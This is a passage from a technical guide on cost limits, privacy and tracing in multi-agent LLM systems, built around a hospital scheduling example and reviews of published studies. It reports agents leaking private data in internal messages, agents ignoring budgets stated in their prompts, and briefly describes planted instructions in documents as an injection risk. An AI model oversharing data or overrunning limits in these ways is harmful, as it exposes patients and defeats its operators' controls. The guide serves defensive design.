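Limiting iterations is a poor way to limit spending. Khan ran a retry loop with a budget of two cents under three frameworks that counted steps or turns, and all three overspent in every one of 30 runs. With a budget of about half a cent, the overshoot reached 1,395% of the limit. The frameworks weren't broken, because their limits were not advertised as spending limits. But one step can use very many tokens. In one catalogued case, a component that monitored other agents sent up to two million tokens in a single call.

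Khan also tested two tools that do track spending, and these overspent in all 30 runs too. They added up the cost only after each call returned, so they could refuse the next call but not the one that exceeded the budget.

### One deadline for the whole request

Timeouts for individual calls can add up to more time than a patient will wait. Suppose the hospital's website times out after three minutes, but the insurance agent may query the insurer up to three times and wait 90 seconds each time. The agent could then wait up to four and a half minutes, even though nobody will read an answer that arrives after three.

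To avoid this, the harness sets one deadline when the request arrives and passes it down with every delegation. If the patient writes at 10:00:00, the request must end by 10:03:00. When the coordinator delegates the payment question to the insurance agent at 10:00:50, the coordinator's harness sets that agent's deadline at 10:02:20, which leaves 40 seconds for moving the appointment and sending the text. The insurance agent's harness gives the insurer until 10:02:10, so the agent has ten seconds to report back. Every retry has to fit into the remaining time, and no harness should start a model call that can't finish in time.

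The hospital can set the total time limit by adding up typical waits. If each model call takes up to ten seconds, as Zheng and colleagues assumed, the knee-scan request's twelve calls could take two minutes. Stevens Institute of Technology gives rougher, lower estimates of 0.8 seconds for a call and 10 to 30 seconds for a coordinator and workers that also review their own output. These estimates differ enough that a builder should measure the actual system.

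Different organisations' clocks may disagree, so the message to the insurer should state the number of seconds left instead of a time of day. When that time runs out, the hospital can't force the insurer's agent to stop, but it can stop waiting. The three-minute clock has to pause while a call is on hold for a nurse's approval, or every urgent cancellation would fail before anyone could respond. The spending total should carry over when the run resumes, since otherwise each approval would reset the budget.

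### Dividing one budget among agents

The ten agents that could each spend $5 exceeded their run's $20 limit because nothing connected their allowances. Ye and Tan propose a framework, Agent Contracts, that connects them. A contract has seven parts: what the agent receives, what it must produce, the skills it may use, its resource budgets, its time limit, the criteria for success, and the conditions that end the work. An agent that delegates must issue a contract to each worker and take the worker's budgets out of its own.

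The central rule is conservation. For every resource *r*, such as tokens or dollars, the consumption *c*ⱼ of all agents *j* together must stay within the parent's budget *B*:

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*.

The framework enforces this by giving agents allowances that sum to no more than *B* and halting any agent that uses up its allowance. If a worker starts three more agents, their allowances come out of the worker's, so the number of agents no longer affects the total. The tree of 85 agents would share one budget, which at $20 is about 24 cents per agent.

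With fixed shares, an agent that needs more than its part would still have to stop while others have money left. To avoid this, Ye and Tan have the parent keep a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, and have agents that finish early return what they have left. With a budget of $20 and a reserve of $2, each of ten agents starts with $1.80. If one finishes after spending $0.60, it returns $1.20, and the reserve grows to $3.20. An agent that needs $3.00 can then draw the missing $1.20 and still leave $2.00 for the others. Equal shares are suitable when nothing is known about the tasks. If the parent can estimate their difficulty, it can divide the money in proportion, or agents can request amounts up to a maximum.

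The conservation rule guarantees that a team stays within its budget only if the framework halts each agent before it exceeds its allowance. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their framework measures a call's token use only after the call returns, so one large call can exceed an allowance. In 50 test runs of a research team with three agents, one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the framework halted it. Ye and Tan still count no violations of the rule, because the allowances never summed to more than the team's budget of 100,000 tokens. If that budget had been fully allocated and all three agents had overshot by the same 40%, the team would have used 140,000 tokens.

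### What the contract experiments measured

Ye and Tan's best-known result is a 90% reduction in token use. They tested two agents on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote programs, and the other tested them and asked for revisions. The agents attempted each problem once with a contract and once without.

| | With contract | Without contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 50,000 | None |
| Iteration limit | 3 | 6 |
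| Information about the budget | In the prompt and in updates during the run | None |
| Mean tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Mean iterations | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The saving is real, but it must have come from the contract version's lower iteration limit, its different prompts, or both. The token limit can't have stopped any run, because Ye and Tan report a variance of 10.1 million for token use under contract, and a single run of 50,000 tokens would have raised that to about 30 million.

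Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the mean, so a few runs must have used an extremely large number of tokens. A limit is meant to prevent such runs. The average saving of 90% is a less useful forecast for a system whose runs seldom use that many.

The difference in success, 37 problems against 42, is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but with only 70 problems tested, the contract may still have reduced success. A builder would have to weigh a possible loss of seven percentage points against a cost per solved problem that was nearly nine times lower.

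In a smaller test, an agent wrote crisis announcements in 24 scenarios. Contracts with a quality threshold and an iteration limit reduced token use by 23% without a significant change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything, so a limit can sometimes help an agent finish a task as well as save money.

### Two agents and one dollar

A shared budget fails if agents check it and spend from it in separate steps. Suppose the ten-agent run has spent $19.00 of its $20.00 budget.

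1. Agent A's harness reads the balance, $1.00, and approves a call that will cost $0.80.
2. Before that call returns, agent B's harness also reads $1.00 and approves a call that will cost $0.80.
3. Both calls return. The run has spent $20.60.

If two harnesses each read a shared balance of $1.00 and then spend $0.80, the run goes $0.60 over budget, even though each check was correct when it ran. The record may also hide the error. If each harness subtracts $0.80 from the $1.00 it read and saves the result, the recorded balance will be $0.20. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the order of the operations. Model calls make it likely because seconds pass between the check and the charge.

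The remedy is atomic reservation. Before a call starts, the software checks that the balance covers the call's highest possible cost and subtracts that cost, all in one indivisible operation. After the call, it returns the unspent part to the balance.

```
reserve(amount):        # no other reservation can run in between
    if balance < amount: refuse or wait
    balance = balance - amount

settle(amount, actual_cost):
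    balance = balance + amount - actual_cost
```

Agent A's reservation of $0.80 leaves $0.20, so agent B has to wait or go without.

Khan tested this with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent) and each made one 23-unit call at the same time. Without a lock to keep other code out during the operation, all three agents passed the check and together spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, they stayed within the budget in all 30. The trials were nearly identical, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't give an error rate.

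The locked version admitted one agent and refused the others, although the budget could have covered two calls. It reserved 31 units for each 23-unit call, so two reservations would have come to 62 units, more than the 60 available. If the refused agents had waited for the first call to settle, 37 units would have been left, enough for a second reservation. A builder can therefore recover some of the lost work by making agents queue for a few seconds, if their deadline allows it.

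Khan's own remedy uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. In Khan's library, a budget is a value that the program can spend, split or hand over but never copy. If a programmer gives the same budget to two agents, the program doesn't compile, so the race can't reach production. When Khan split the 60 units into three budgets of 20, the library rejected all three calls because each needed to reserve 31. With 100 units, it allowed all three calls, which used 69 in total.

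An ordinary counter with a correct lock kept within the budget as reliably as the Rust library. The library's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the programmer remembering the lock. Most builders can't use it without rewriting their systems, because none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust. Khan estimates that the library could have prevented at most 12 of the 110 entries outright. For the rest, it would limit the loss, as any working budget would.

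The library and an ordinary lock also work only within one running program. If the hospital's agents run on several machines, the balance has to be in a database or gateway that they all use. Reservations should expire, because otherwise the money reserved for an agent that crashes during a call will never be released.

### Estimating a call before it runs

To reserve money, the software needs an upper bound on a cost it doesn't yet know. The harness has the input text, so it can estimate the number of input tokens, and it can tell the provider to stop the output at a maximum length. The reservation is then

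(input tokens × input price) + (maximum output tokens × output price).

The estimate must err on the high side, and it is often far too high. Khan's default method, which works from the length of the text and adds a safety margin, reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost. The median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls raised the average. A version that learns from earlier calls had a median of 2.1 times. If the provider counts the input tokens first, the excess falls to 10% or less, but counting takes 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, which would add 11 to 21 seconds over the hospital's twelve calls.

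Some of the money in a tight budget will therefore go unused. Khan added the library to Rig, an existing Rust framework for agents, and ran 40 tasks on a five-cent budget. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost of about 0.18 cents per call, but the average reservation was just over one cent, or 5.64 times the cost. When four agents shared the same five cents, they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, because the budget went to whichever agent requested it first. A builder who needs every agent to finish should give each a guaranteed share.

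The cost of models that reason before answering is harder to predict. Providers bill for the reasoning tokens even though they may not appear in the output, and Khan puts the hidden part at 5 to 50 times the visible part. Khan also says the maximum output length doesn't restrict these tokens. That may depend on the provider and the setting, so a builder should check whether the maximum includes them. If it doesn't, the actual cost can exceed the reservation. If it does, the maximum has to be high enough for the hardest question, which makes the reservation far too large for an easy one. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost for such models. Providers offer settings that restrict the reasoning, and the hospital should use those first and then budget for the total.

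Even with a perfect estimate, a spending limit depends on accurate usage reports afterwards. If a provider's response omits some of the usage, the software will return too much money to the balance. Khan cites four fault reports of missing or wrong usage data in one framework. In a simulation where the provider reported half the real cost, 666 of 1,000 runs went over budget, and the average overrun across all runs was 14%. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every run went over, by an average of 138%. Checking the balance against actual billing after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. The hospital should therefore regularly compare its own totals with the provider's.

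### When an agent reaches a limit

A limit that returns only an error can increase spending, because a coordinator that reads "task failed" may delegate the task again. The reply should state which limit ended the work, what the agent had already done and whether a retry makes sense. Ye and Tan give every contract one of four final states: fulfilled, violated (a resource ran out), expired (the time ran out) or terminated (someone cancelled it). The distinction is useful because a retry might help after a slow response but not after a loop.

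Suppose the hospital's deadline passes after the coordinator has moved the scan but before the messaging agent has written to the patient. The harness could return this:

```
status:     expired (request deadline, 3 minutes)
done:       knee scan moved from Thursday to Tuesday
not done:   confirmation text to patient
spent:      $0.31 of $1.00
next step:  do not repeat the move; staff to contact patient
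```

The harness should compile the record from its own log, since the agent may have no budget left to write one with a model call. It should also never present partial work as a finished answer. Khan quotes a developer of one framework who refused to shorten an agent's overlong history automatically because that "would introduce silent errors". Handling limits well is still uncommon. When a user of OpenAI's agent kit asked what should happen after an agent ran out of turns, a developer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

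Better still, the hospital can avoid stopping at such a bad moment by having the coordinator's harness reserve time and money for the follow-up text message before the coordinator moves an appointment. If too little remains, the harness stops the coordinator before the move, while the patient still has a valid appointment on Thursday. ZenML and Ye and Tan both give the example of a warning at 80% of a budget, which also lets an agent wrap up its work. The warning can't replace the limit, however. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their prompts. The controls that stop and isolate agents handle any agent that keeps running after its limit.

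Tight limits can reduce accuracy. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three sets of limits. With no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, it solved 70%. With moderate reasoning and 90 seconds, it solved 86% and used 75% more tokens. The time limit may have mattered more than the reasoning. At 30 seconds, 26% of the puzzles timed out, and if each of those counted as a failure, timeouts account for most of the 30% that the model got wrong. A team that sees accuracy fall after introducing limits should check how many runs were cut off before attributing the drop to the model.

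Planning for a small budget can work better than cutting off a system designed for a large one. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) chooses the models and their arrangement before the run starts, so that the expected cost fits the budget. On school mathematics, harder mathematics and short programming tasks, its systems were about as accurate as those of three existing frameworks and cost up to 86% less. Under tight budgets, it favoured simpler arrangements of agents. But it plans with estimates, such as 500 input tokens per call, and an agent that rereads a growing history will soon exceed them, so the system still needs a spending limit while it runs.

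The hospital should review the requests that its limits stop. If most of them were stuck in loops, the limits are working as intended. If requests for patients with complicated insurance keep reaching the $1.00 limit, the hospital can raise the limit for that kind of request or find out why the insurance agent needs so many calls.

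## Protecting data that passes between agents

A request can stay within every limit and still carry a patient's diagnosis to an agent that doesn't need it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes such a case from an audit of real healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record in a delegation message, then gave the user a clean appointment confirmation that would have passed any check on outputs.

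The same could happen to the patient with the knee scan. Suppose the coordinator asks the records agent about booking requirements, gets back her whole file, and includes it as background when it delegates to the insurance agent. The text on her phone would still give only the new date and time. Each agent opened only files it was allowed to open, so the tokens and policies on tool calls would not have stopped this.

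### What a message should contain

Data minimisation is the principle that nobody should collect, use or share data that a task doesn't need. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why agents make it harder to follow. Ordinary software works from fixed fields, whereas an agent has to work out from a request in plain language which data the task requires. For the knee scan, a person can settle this in advance:

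| Message | Needs | Does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator to records agent | The appointment, the question | The patient's remarks about her insurance |
| Records agent to coordinator | Type of scan, length, latest date | Diagnosis, medication, referral letter |
| Coordinator to insurance agent | Membership number, procedure code, date | Anything else from the file |
| Coordinator to messaging agent | Date, time, place | The reason for the scan |

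The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity adds a second test. A flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. Those norms depend on the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and on the terms under which it was given. The patient told her doctor about her knee so that the hospital could treat it. Those terms allow the information to be passed to a radiologist but not to her employer.

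A message can be minimal and still fail this test. If her employer's agent asked whether she would be at the hospital on Tuesday, even a one-word "yes" would break the terms. The hospital therefore has to control who receives each fact as well as how many facts a message contains.

### What AgentLeak measured

AgentLeak is a set of 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario gives the agents a task and a store of typically 29 private fields, of which the task needs about three. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable traces.

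They list seven channels through which data can escape: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the agents create. They measured three of these at scale. Software searched each channel for planted markers and known formats such as card numbers, and a language model then looked for paraphrases. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94.

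| Channel | Traces with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three channels, two agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the work made the final outputs cleaner but increased the total exposure, because a single agent has nobody to send messages to.

In 2,076 of the paper's 4,979 traces (41.7%), the final output was clean but a message or the memory leaked. This is the source of the paper's best-known figure, that checks on final outputs miss 41.7% of violations. But that percentage is a share of all traces, and only 68.9% of them leaked at all. Output checks would have missed about 61% (41.7 / 68.9) of the traces that leaked.

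The exact rates deserve some caution because the paper defines a leak inconsistently. The formal definition exempts the fields that the task needs, but a table of definitions treats every private field as forbidden in internal messages, which would count some legitimate sharing as leakage. The paper's explanation for the high rate also doesn't fit its results. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs, and El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment. But the attack-free runs in the main experiment leaked at 69.3%, so the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the prompts or the choice of scenarios.

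The finding that messages leaked more often than final outputs is more dependable than the rates themselves. It held for all five models and in all four fields of work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest rates, had leak rates of 28.1% for messages and 3.3% for outputs.

### Newer models

All five of those models date from 2024. The better evidence on the strongest models of 2026 concerns what agents send to outsiders. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and framework on 936 office tasks involving email, documents, calendars and similar applications. In one, a recruiter asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent included details from the candidate's background check.

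Every combination completed more than 93% of the tasks, but they differed greatly in how often they leaked data. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% under one framework and 45.0% under another. With five attempts at each task, the share in which Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once rose to 46.0%. *Capable but Careless* (2026) found a similar spread among agents that operate a computer, from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

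Agents would leak less in ordinary office work than they did in AgentCIScope, because Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing and kept only tasks on which another recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The differences between kinds of data are more informative than the overall rates. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect, 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. Current models are fairly good at recognising that a card number is private, but much worse at recognising that a travel booking can be.

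*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) examines internal messages more directly. Ogundoyin and Ikram added agents that had no right to the private data to 485 AgentLeak scenarios and counted how often the data reached one of them. With GPT-5-mini, this happened in 57% to 66% of scenarios, depending on how the agents were arranged. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it happened in 9% to 12%, although the same model leaked data in 93.7% of Guo and colleagues' tasks.

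The framework mattered even more than the model. With the same model and the original scenarios, the leak rate was 43.4% under AutoGen and 0.3% under Google's Agent Development Kit. A builder therefore can't apply a leak rate from any of these papers to another system. The hospital has to plant recognisable false data in its own files and search its own messages for that data.

Telling agents to keep information private reduces leaks but doesn't prevent them. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a social network of AI agents and found that leak rates stayed above 37.8% even when the agents had explicit privacy instructions. Agents were also eight times as likely to disclose sensitive information after another agent had done so.

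### Is sharing inside one system a leak?

The hospital runs all four agents, so one could argue that a message between them is no more a leak than a program passing a value between functions, since nobody outside the hospital has learned anything.

El Yagoubi and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish sharing more data than a task needs, which breaks a minimisation policy, from the extra risk this creates and from an actual breach, in which data reaches someone unauthorised. AgentLeak mostly measures excessive sharing, so its 68.8% is not a rate of data breaches.

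However, that argument does not justify ignoring internal messages. The coordinator is not allowed to open medical records, but this restriction achieves nothing if the records agent sends it one. Once the record is in the coordinator's prompt, a planted instruction or a single bad delegation can leak it outside the organization through the insurance or messaging agent. Copies may also remain in memory and logs long after the patient has her answer.

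According to El Yagoubi and colleagues, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "minimum necessary" standard in US health privacy law and Quebec's Law 25 all require organisations to limit internal use of sensitive data. They add that regulators have not settled how these laws classify messages between agents.

The seriousness of sharing too much data depends on what the receiving agent can do. Sending a full record to an agent with no memory or outside connections is a minor fault, but sending it to the insurance agent is serious. The hospital should therefore start by protecting messages to agents that can reach outsiders.

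### Fixed message formats

A message schema lists the fields that a message may contain and the values that each field may take. The records agent's reply could have this one:

```
booking_requirements:
    appointment:  reference issued for this request
    scan_type:    one code from the hospital's list
    minutes:      whole number from 5 to 180
    latest_date:  date
    no other fields
```

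The harness rejects any reply that doesn't match the required fields. None of those fields can hold the diagnosis or a sentence planted in a referral letter. Adding a free-text "notes" field would remove most of this protection.

Asking a model for structured output does not enforce a schema. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested four 2024 models by asking them for private data and varying the recipient and the format. In free text, the models leaked in 83.3% of cases when told the recipient was a person and 94.8% when told it was an AI agent. In JSON, they leaked in 82.6% of cases for a person and 83.1% for an agent. The JSON format removed nearly all of the extra leakage to agents, but the models still leaked in most of these deliberately difficult cases because nothing limited which fields they could fill in.

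Free-text handoffs can also lose the conditions attached to a fact, such as "for the scheduler only". In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that this tended to happen when one agent summarised a conversation for the next, which then received private facts with nothing to mark them as private. On a scale where 1 means that every condition survived word for word, ordinary summaries scored about 0.80 and summaries limited to 25 words about 0.57, while almost all the facts survived in both.

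Clearer wording of the condition also reduced leaks. With vague wording such as "use discretion", the three tested models leaked in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases. Explicit prohibitions brought this below 15%. When each fact came with a machine-readable list of permitted audiences, the two main models leaked in none of 48 cases. Those lists came from the test's answer key, however, and when Wang and colleagues corrupted them, leaks returned in 44 of 48 cases. The hospital can write such a list once for each field, with a privacy officer, so that no agent has to infer the permitted audiences during a run.

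Requests for confirmation need particular care. In the long conversations that Ogundoyin and Ikram studied, 25.9% of the turns that asked an agent to confirm something disclosed the private value, compared with less than 3% of every other kind of turn. A schema can restrict replies to these requests to yes or no.

Narrow messages can leave out information that the receiving agent needs. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of agents that delegate web searches, found that coordinators often missed such information, including the fact that a search had failed or the sources behind an answer. The hospital's schema should therefore include a status and, for any failure, a reason, both chosen from fixed lists.

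### Redaction

Some messages need free text, such as a patient's question for her doctor. Redaction software searches the text before delivery and removes or replaces private values.

El Yagoubi and colleagues built an interceptor for AgentLeak that did this to internal messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents had lost data they needed. The interceptor used each scenario's list of private fields. A hospital has such a list for names and membership numbers but not for everything a doctor might write in a note.

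Ogundoyin and Ikram's results show that redaction is much harder when the software has to find the private values itself. Their tool, RECONS, detects a private value, checks whether the recipient is allowed to have it, and changes it if not.

| Method | Forbidden values still readable | Permitted values still readable |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an open-source redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redact every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
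| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Checking the recipient preserved far more legitimate sharing and barely reduced protection. The evidence for the right-hand column is thin, though, because only 10 of the 405 test scenarios contained a value that anyone was permitted to share. The paper also reports that 0% of permitted values stayed readable with no protection, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of the measure.

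The middle column shows a more serious problem. In 95.5% of the remaining leaks, the detector had never flagged the value, so no rule about recipients could have prevented them. RECONS left 17.6% of forbidden names and addresses readable, compared with 55.7% of values that are private because of their meaning, such as diagnoses and internal notes. Redaction is therefore weakest on the data the hospital most needs to protect, and it should back up a schema rather than replace one.

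Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a stricter rule, which blocked a value if its recipient could pass it on to someone unauthorised. It blocked 14 of 17 legitimate disclosures. In a connected system nearly everyone can reach everyone else, so a useful rule has to track where data actually goes.

### References and scoped memory

The coordinator can have a patient texted without receiving her phone number. It can pass the messaging agent a reference to the appointment, and the messaging agent's harness can look up the number with its own credential. The insurance agent's harness can fetch the membership number and procedure code in the same way. The coordinator's model can't repeat any of these details because they never appear in its prompt.

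The reference should be random, work for only one request and expire when that request ends. The lookup must also check who is making the request, or anyone who obtains the reference could use it to retrieve the data. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes graded access, in which an agent may read a document's description, selected fields or the whole text, and the data's owner sets the highest level that any sub-agent can receive. The design is untested, and the paper notes that its main limit is that an agent that can read a value can also paste it into another agent's prompt. References protect data from the coordinator, but the records agent still needs the schema because it has to read the file.

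Shared memory needs similar limits. The hospital can give each request its own store, name the agents that may read each entry, and delete the store when the request ends. To remember that a patient prefers mornings, it can save that preference as a field in her profile instead of letting an agent keep notes.

In AgentLeak, every trace with a memory leak also had a leak in a message or an output, so a builder with little time should fix messages first. Memory can still spread data further than messages do. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared two frameworks running a hierarchy of seven agents. In AutoGen, where agents pass messages along, private data reached unauthorised agents in 34.0% of runs when at least one was a direct neighbour of the agent that first held the data, but in 2.8% when the data had to go through an intermediary. In LangGraph, which keeps a shared state, the figures were 55.9%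 and 60.3%, so distance gave no protection. Ogundoyin and Ikram think the shared state explains this but note that other differences between the frameworks may contribute.

### Information-flow labels

All of these measures require someone to anticipate which data will appear where. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, instead attaches a label to each piece of data and calculates the label of everything derived from it. Ordinary software keeps the labels, so a model can't bypass them by generating persuasive text.

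A secrecy label can be the set of parties permitted to read the data. A trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced it. If a message *m* draws on inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *R* stands for the permitted readers, then

*R*(*m*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ),

and *m* counts as trusted only if every input is trusted. As *Flowsh* (2026) states the secrecy policy, data may go out only if all its recipients are permitted to read it. For trust, the usual policy is that untrusted data may not influence actions with consequences.

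For example, the records agent's reply about the knee scan specified a forty-minute MRI within three weeks. The agent's prompt contained four texts when its model wrote this reply.

| Input | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's question | Coordinator, records agent | Yes |
| Hospital's booking rules | All four agents | Yes |
| Hospital doctor's notes | Records agent | Yes |
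| Referral letter from another practice | Records agent | No |

The records agent is the only reader common to all four rows, so the harness is not allowed to deliver the reply to the coordinator. The letter also makes the reply untrusted. If the harness delivered it anyway, the coordinator's context would become untrusted too, and it could no longer move appointments.

Both verdicts follow from the rule, but neither is useful, because the reply is harmless and the coordinator needs it. Any part of a model's prompt can influence its answer, and the software can't tell which parts did, so it has to assume they all did. Each new input can reduce the set of permitted readers or remove trust, and no later input can restore either. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes simple labelling as fundamentally limited because one confidential or untrusted result restricts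 everything the agent does afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documents or release selected private data, which conservative rules prevent.

The main remedy is to keep data with restrictive labels out of the prompt. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a system that stores a tool's result in a variable whenever adding it to the conversation would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the plan depends on the contents, FIDES can have them inspected and restrict the answer to a fixed form.

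CaMeL also separates planning from reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both systems to the programmer Simon Willison's dual-model pattern. In that pattern, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), one model has the tools but never reads untrusted data, while another reads untrusted data but has no tools. Without flow policies, CaMeL still keeps this separation but doesn't check where data goes. RTBAS, a third research system, estimates which earlier texts a tool call depends on and carries forward only their labels. This loosens the restrictions but makes them depend on an estimate.

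In the hospital example, the lookup server could return the three booking fields with their own labels. These would mark the fields as readable by the coordinator, and as trusted because they come from coded entries made by hospital staff. The letter and the notes would stay in variables, so the reply would pass both checks. If the type of scan appears only in the letter, a model without tools can read the letter and choose one code from the hospital's list. A sentence planted in the letter might make the model choose the wrong code, but the model could not send the file anywhere because it has no tools.

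Sending data to anyone outside its permitted readers requires an explicit exception. Flowsh describes a safer kind of exception that allows the release only if no untrusted input could have influenced it. For example, a hospital rule might let the insurance agent send a procedure code to the insurer. With this restriction, the agent could send the code when the patient's request triggered the call, but not after it had read a letter from outside.

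FIDES and CaMeL protect an agent built around one planner. *SafeFlow* (2026) covers a whole workflow of agents. It applies seven fixed labels for things such as sensitive reads and external sends, and rejects outputs it can't classify. A language model may point to the words that justify a label but may not approve a release.

Labels also address some of the harm from combining data, because a summary of two texts inherits the restrictions of both. But a recipient can still combine two messages it was allowed to read. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that individually harmless outputs can reveal a sensitive fact this way. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for such leaks in 172,949 pairs of agents' views and confirmed no case in which two agents could work out a private value that neither had received. Their scenarios weren't designed to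 make such inferences easy, but the result suggests that plain copying is the first problem to fix.

### Following data across several handovers

Some rules depend on where data came from as well as who receives it. Lineage is the recorded path of a piece of data from its origin through every agent that handled it. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) illustrates the need for lineage with an online shop whose policy requires EU customers' personal data to stay in the EU.

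1. The order agent sends an EU customer's data to the shipping agent. The check at this handover allows it, because nobody has yet decided to send the data anywhere else.
2. The shipping agent forwards the data to an analytics agent hosted in a US region. The check at this handover also allows it, because nothing in the message shows that the data came from the EU.

A series of handovers can break a data policy even when each one is acceptable by itself. For example, EU personal data might pass from an order agent to a shipping agent, and then to an analytics agent in the US. Pathak and Jain's system, GAAT, attaches the data's type, sensitivity, legal region and full path to the record of each operation. At the second handover, the policy engine therefore receives the whole path and can apply the rule to all of it instead of only the last step. GAAT can then redirect the data or isolate the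 agent.

To test GAAT, Pathak and Jain built the shop with five live agents and ran 5,000 operations, of which 250 contained a deliberate violation. Each violation was either missing consent, bias above a set threshold, unauthorised access or data leaving its region.

| System | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring dashboard | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Access rules written in Cedar | 76.8% | 2.5% |
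| Separate checks on each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% |

GAAT prevented about 246 of the 250 violations, and the per-agent checks prevented about 197. This does not show that lineage accounts for the difference, because Pathak and Jain withheld the lineage data from all four competitors, which therefore could not enforce rules about where data came from. They withheld it because they considered it part of GAAT's design, and they ran the competitors largely with default settings. A fairer comparison would have given the lineage data to the central gateway, since the gateway came within nine points of GAAT without it. The test also used known violations at a fixed rate, and nobody was trying to evade the checks.

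A second test, on 12,000 traces without planted violations, produced a figure of 99.7%. About 37 violations escaped, or 0.3% of all traces, so the 99.7% seems to be a share of traces, many of which may have contained no violation to prevent. About a quarter of the escapes happened because a timeout or retry had cut the lineage short, and a missing step in the path can make foreign data look local.

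GAAT may also respond too late to prevent violations. Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented if GAAT blocked it before the operation finished. But they measure GAAT's median response time of 127 milliseconds from the end of the operation's record, by which time the data would normally have arrived. For personal data, a builder should hold the message until it passes the check.

Because the hospital's chains are short, it can get most of the benefit with a simpler system. The harness can tag every field with the system it came from and check those tags before anything goes to the insurer or a phone. Free text is harder to trace. Once a model has rewritten a note, the harness has to treat the result as coming from everything in the prompt, just as it does with labels.

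The hospital's record of where its data goes ends at the insurer, whose agent can draw conclusions from whatever it receives. Gradient Institute notes that agents told to keep something private often reveal it while trying to be helpful, for instance by explaining why they are making a request, and that the other side can also learn from patterns in what they refuse and concede. If the insurance agent asks for a quick decision only when a scan is urgent, the insurer can learn about the patient's condition from the deadline, even though every field in the message is permitted. The hospital could avoid this by using the same deadline for every request.

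## Recording what the agents did

Suppose the patient with the knee scan arrives on Tuesday and the radiology desk has no appointment for her. Four harnesses, the calendar, the lookup server and the messaging gateway each kept a log, but her entries are mixed with hundreds of other patients'. Someone has to pick out the entries from her request and put them in order. Matching them by time is unreliable because many requests run at once and the clocks on different machines show different times.

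### Spans, parents and the trace identifier

Distributed tracing records operations as they happen and labels each record to show where it belongs in the run. Each record, called a span, covers one operation, such as a model call. A span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, the identifier of the span it ran inside (its parent), and attributes, which are named values such as the number of tokens used. Only the first span, the root, has no parent. All the spans of one run share a trace identifier, and together they make up the trace. Software can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, even if the spans arrive out of order.

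The trace identifier has to travel with every delegation. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the web standard for this, defines an HTTP header with four parts:

```
traceparent: 00-5d0e8a3f91b24c67a8e1f0937b6cd412-c2a94e17f3068bd5-01

00           version of the format
5d0e...d412  trace identifier, the same for the whole request
c2a9...8bd5  parent: the sender's current span
01           flag: the sender may have recorded this request
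```

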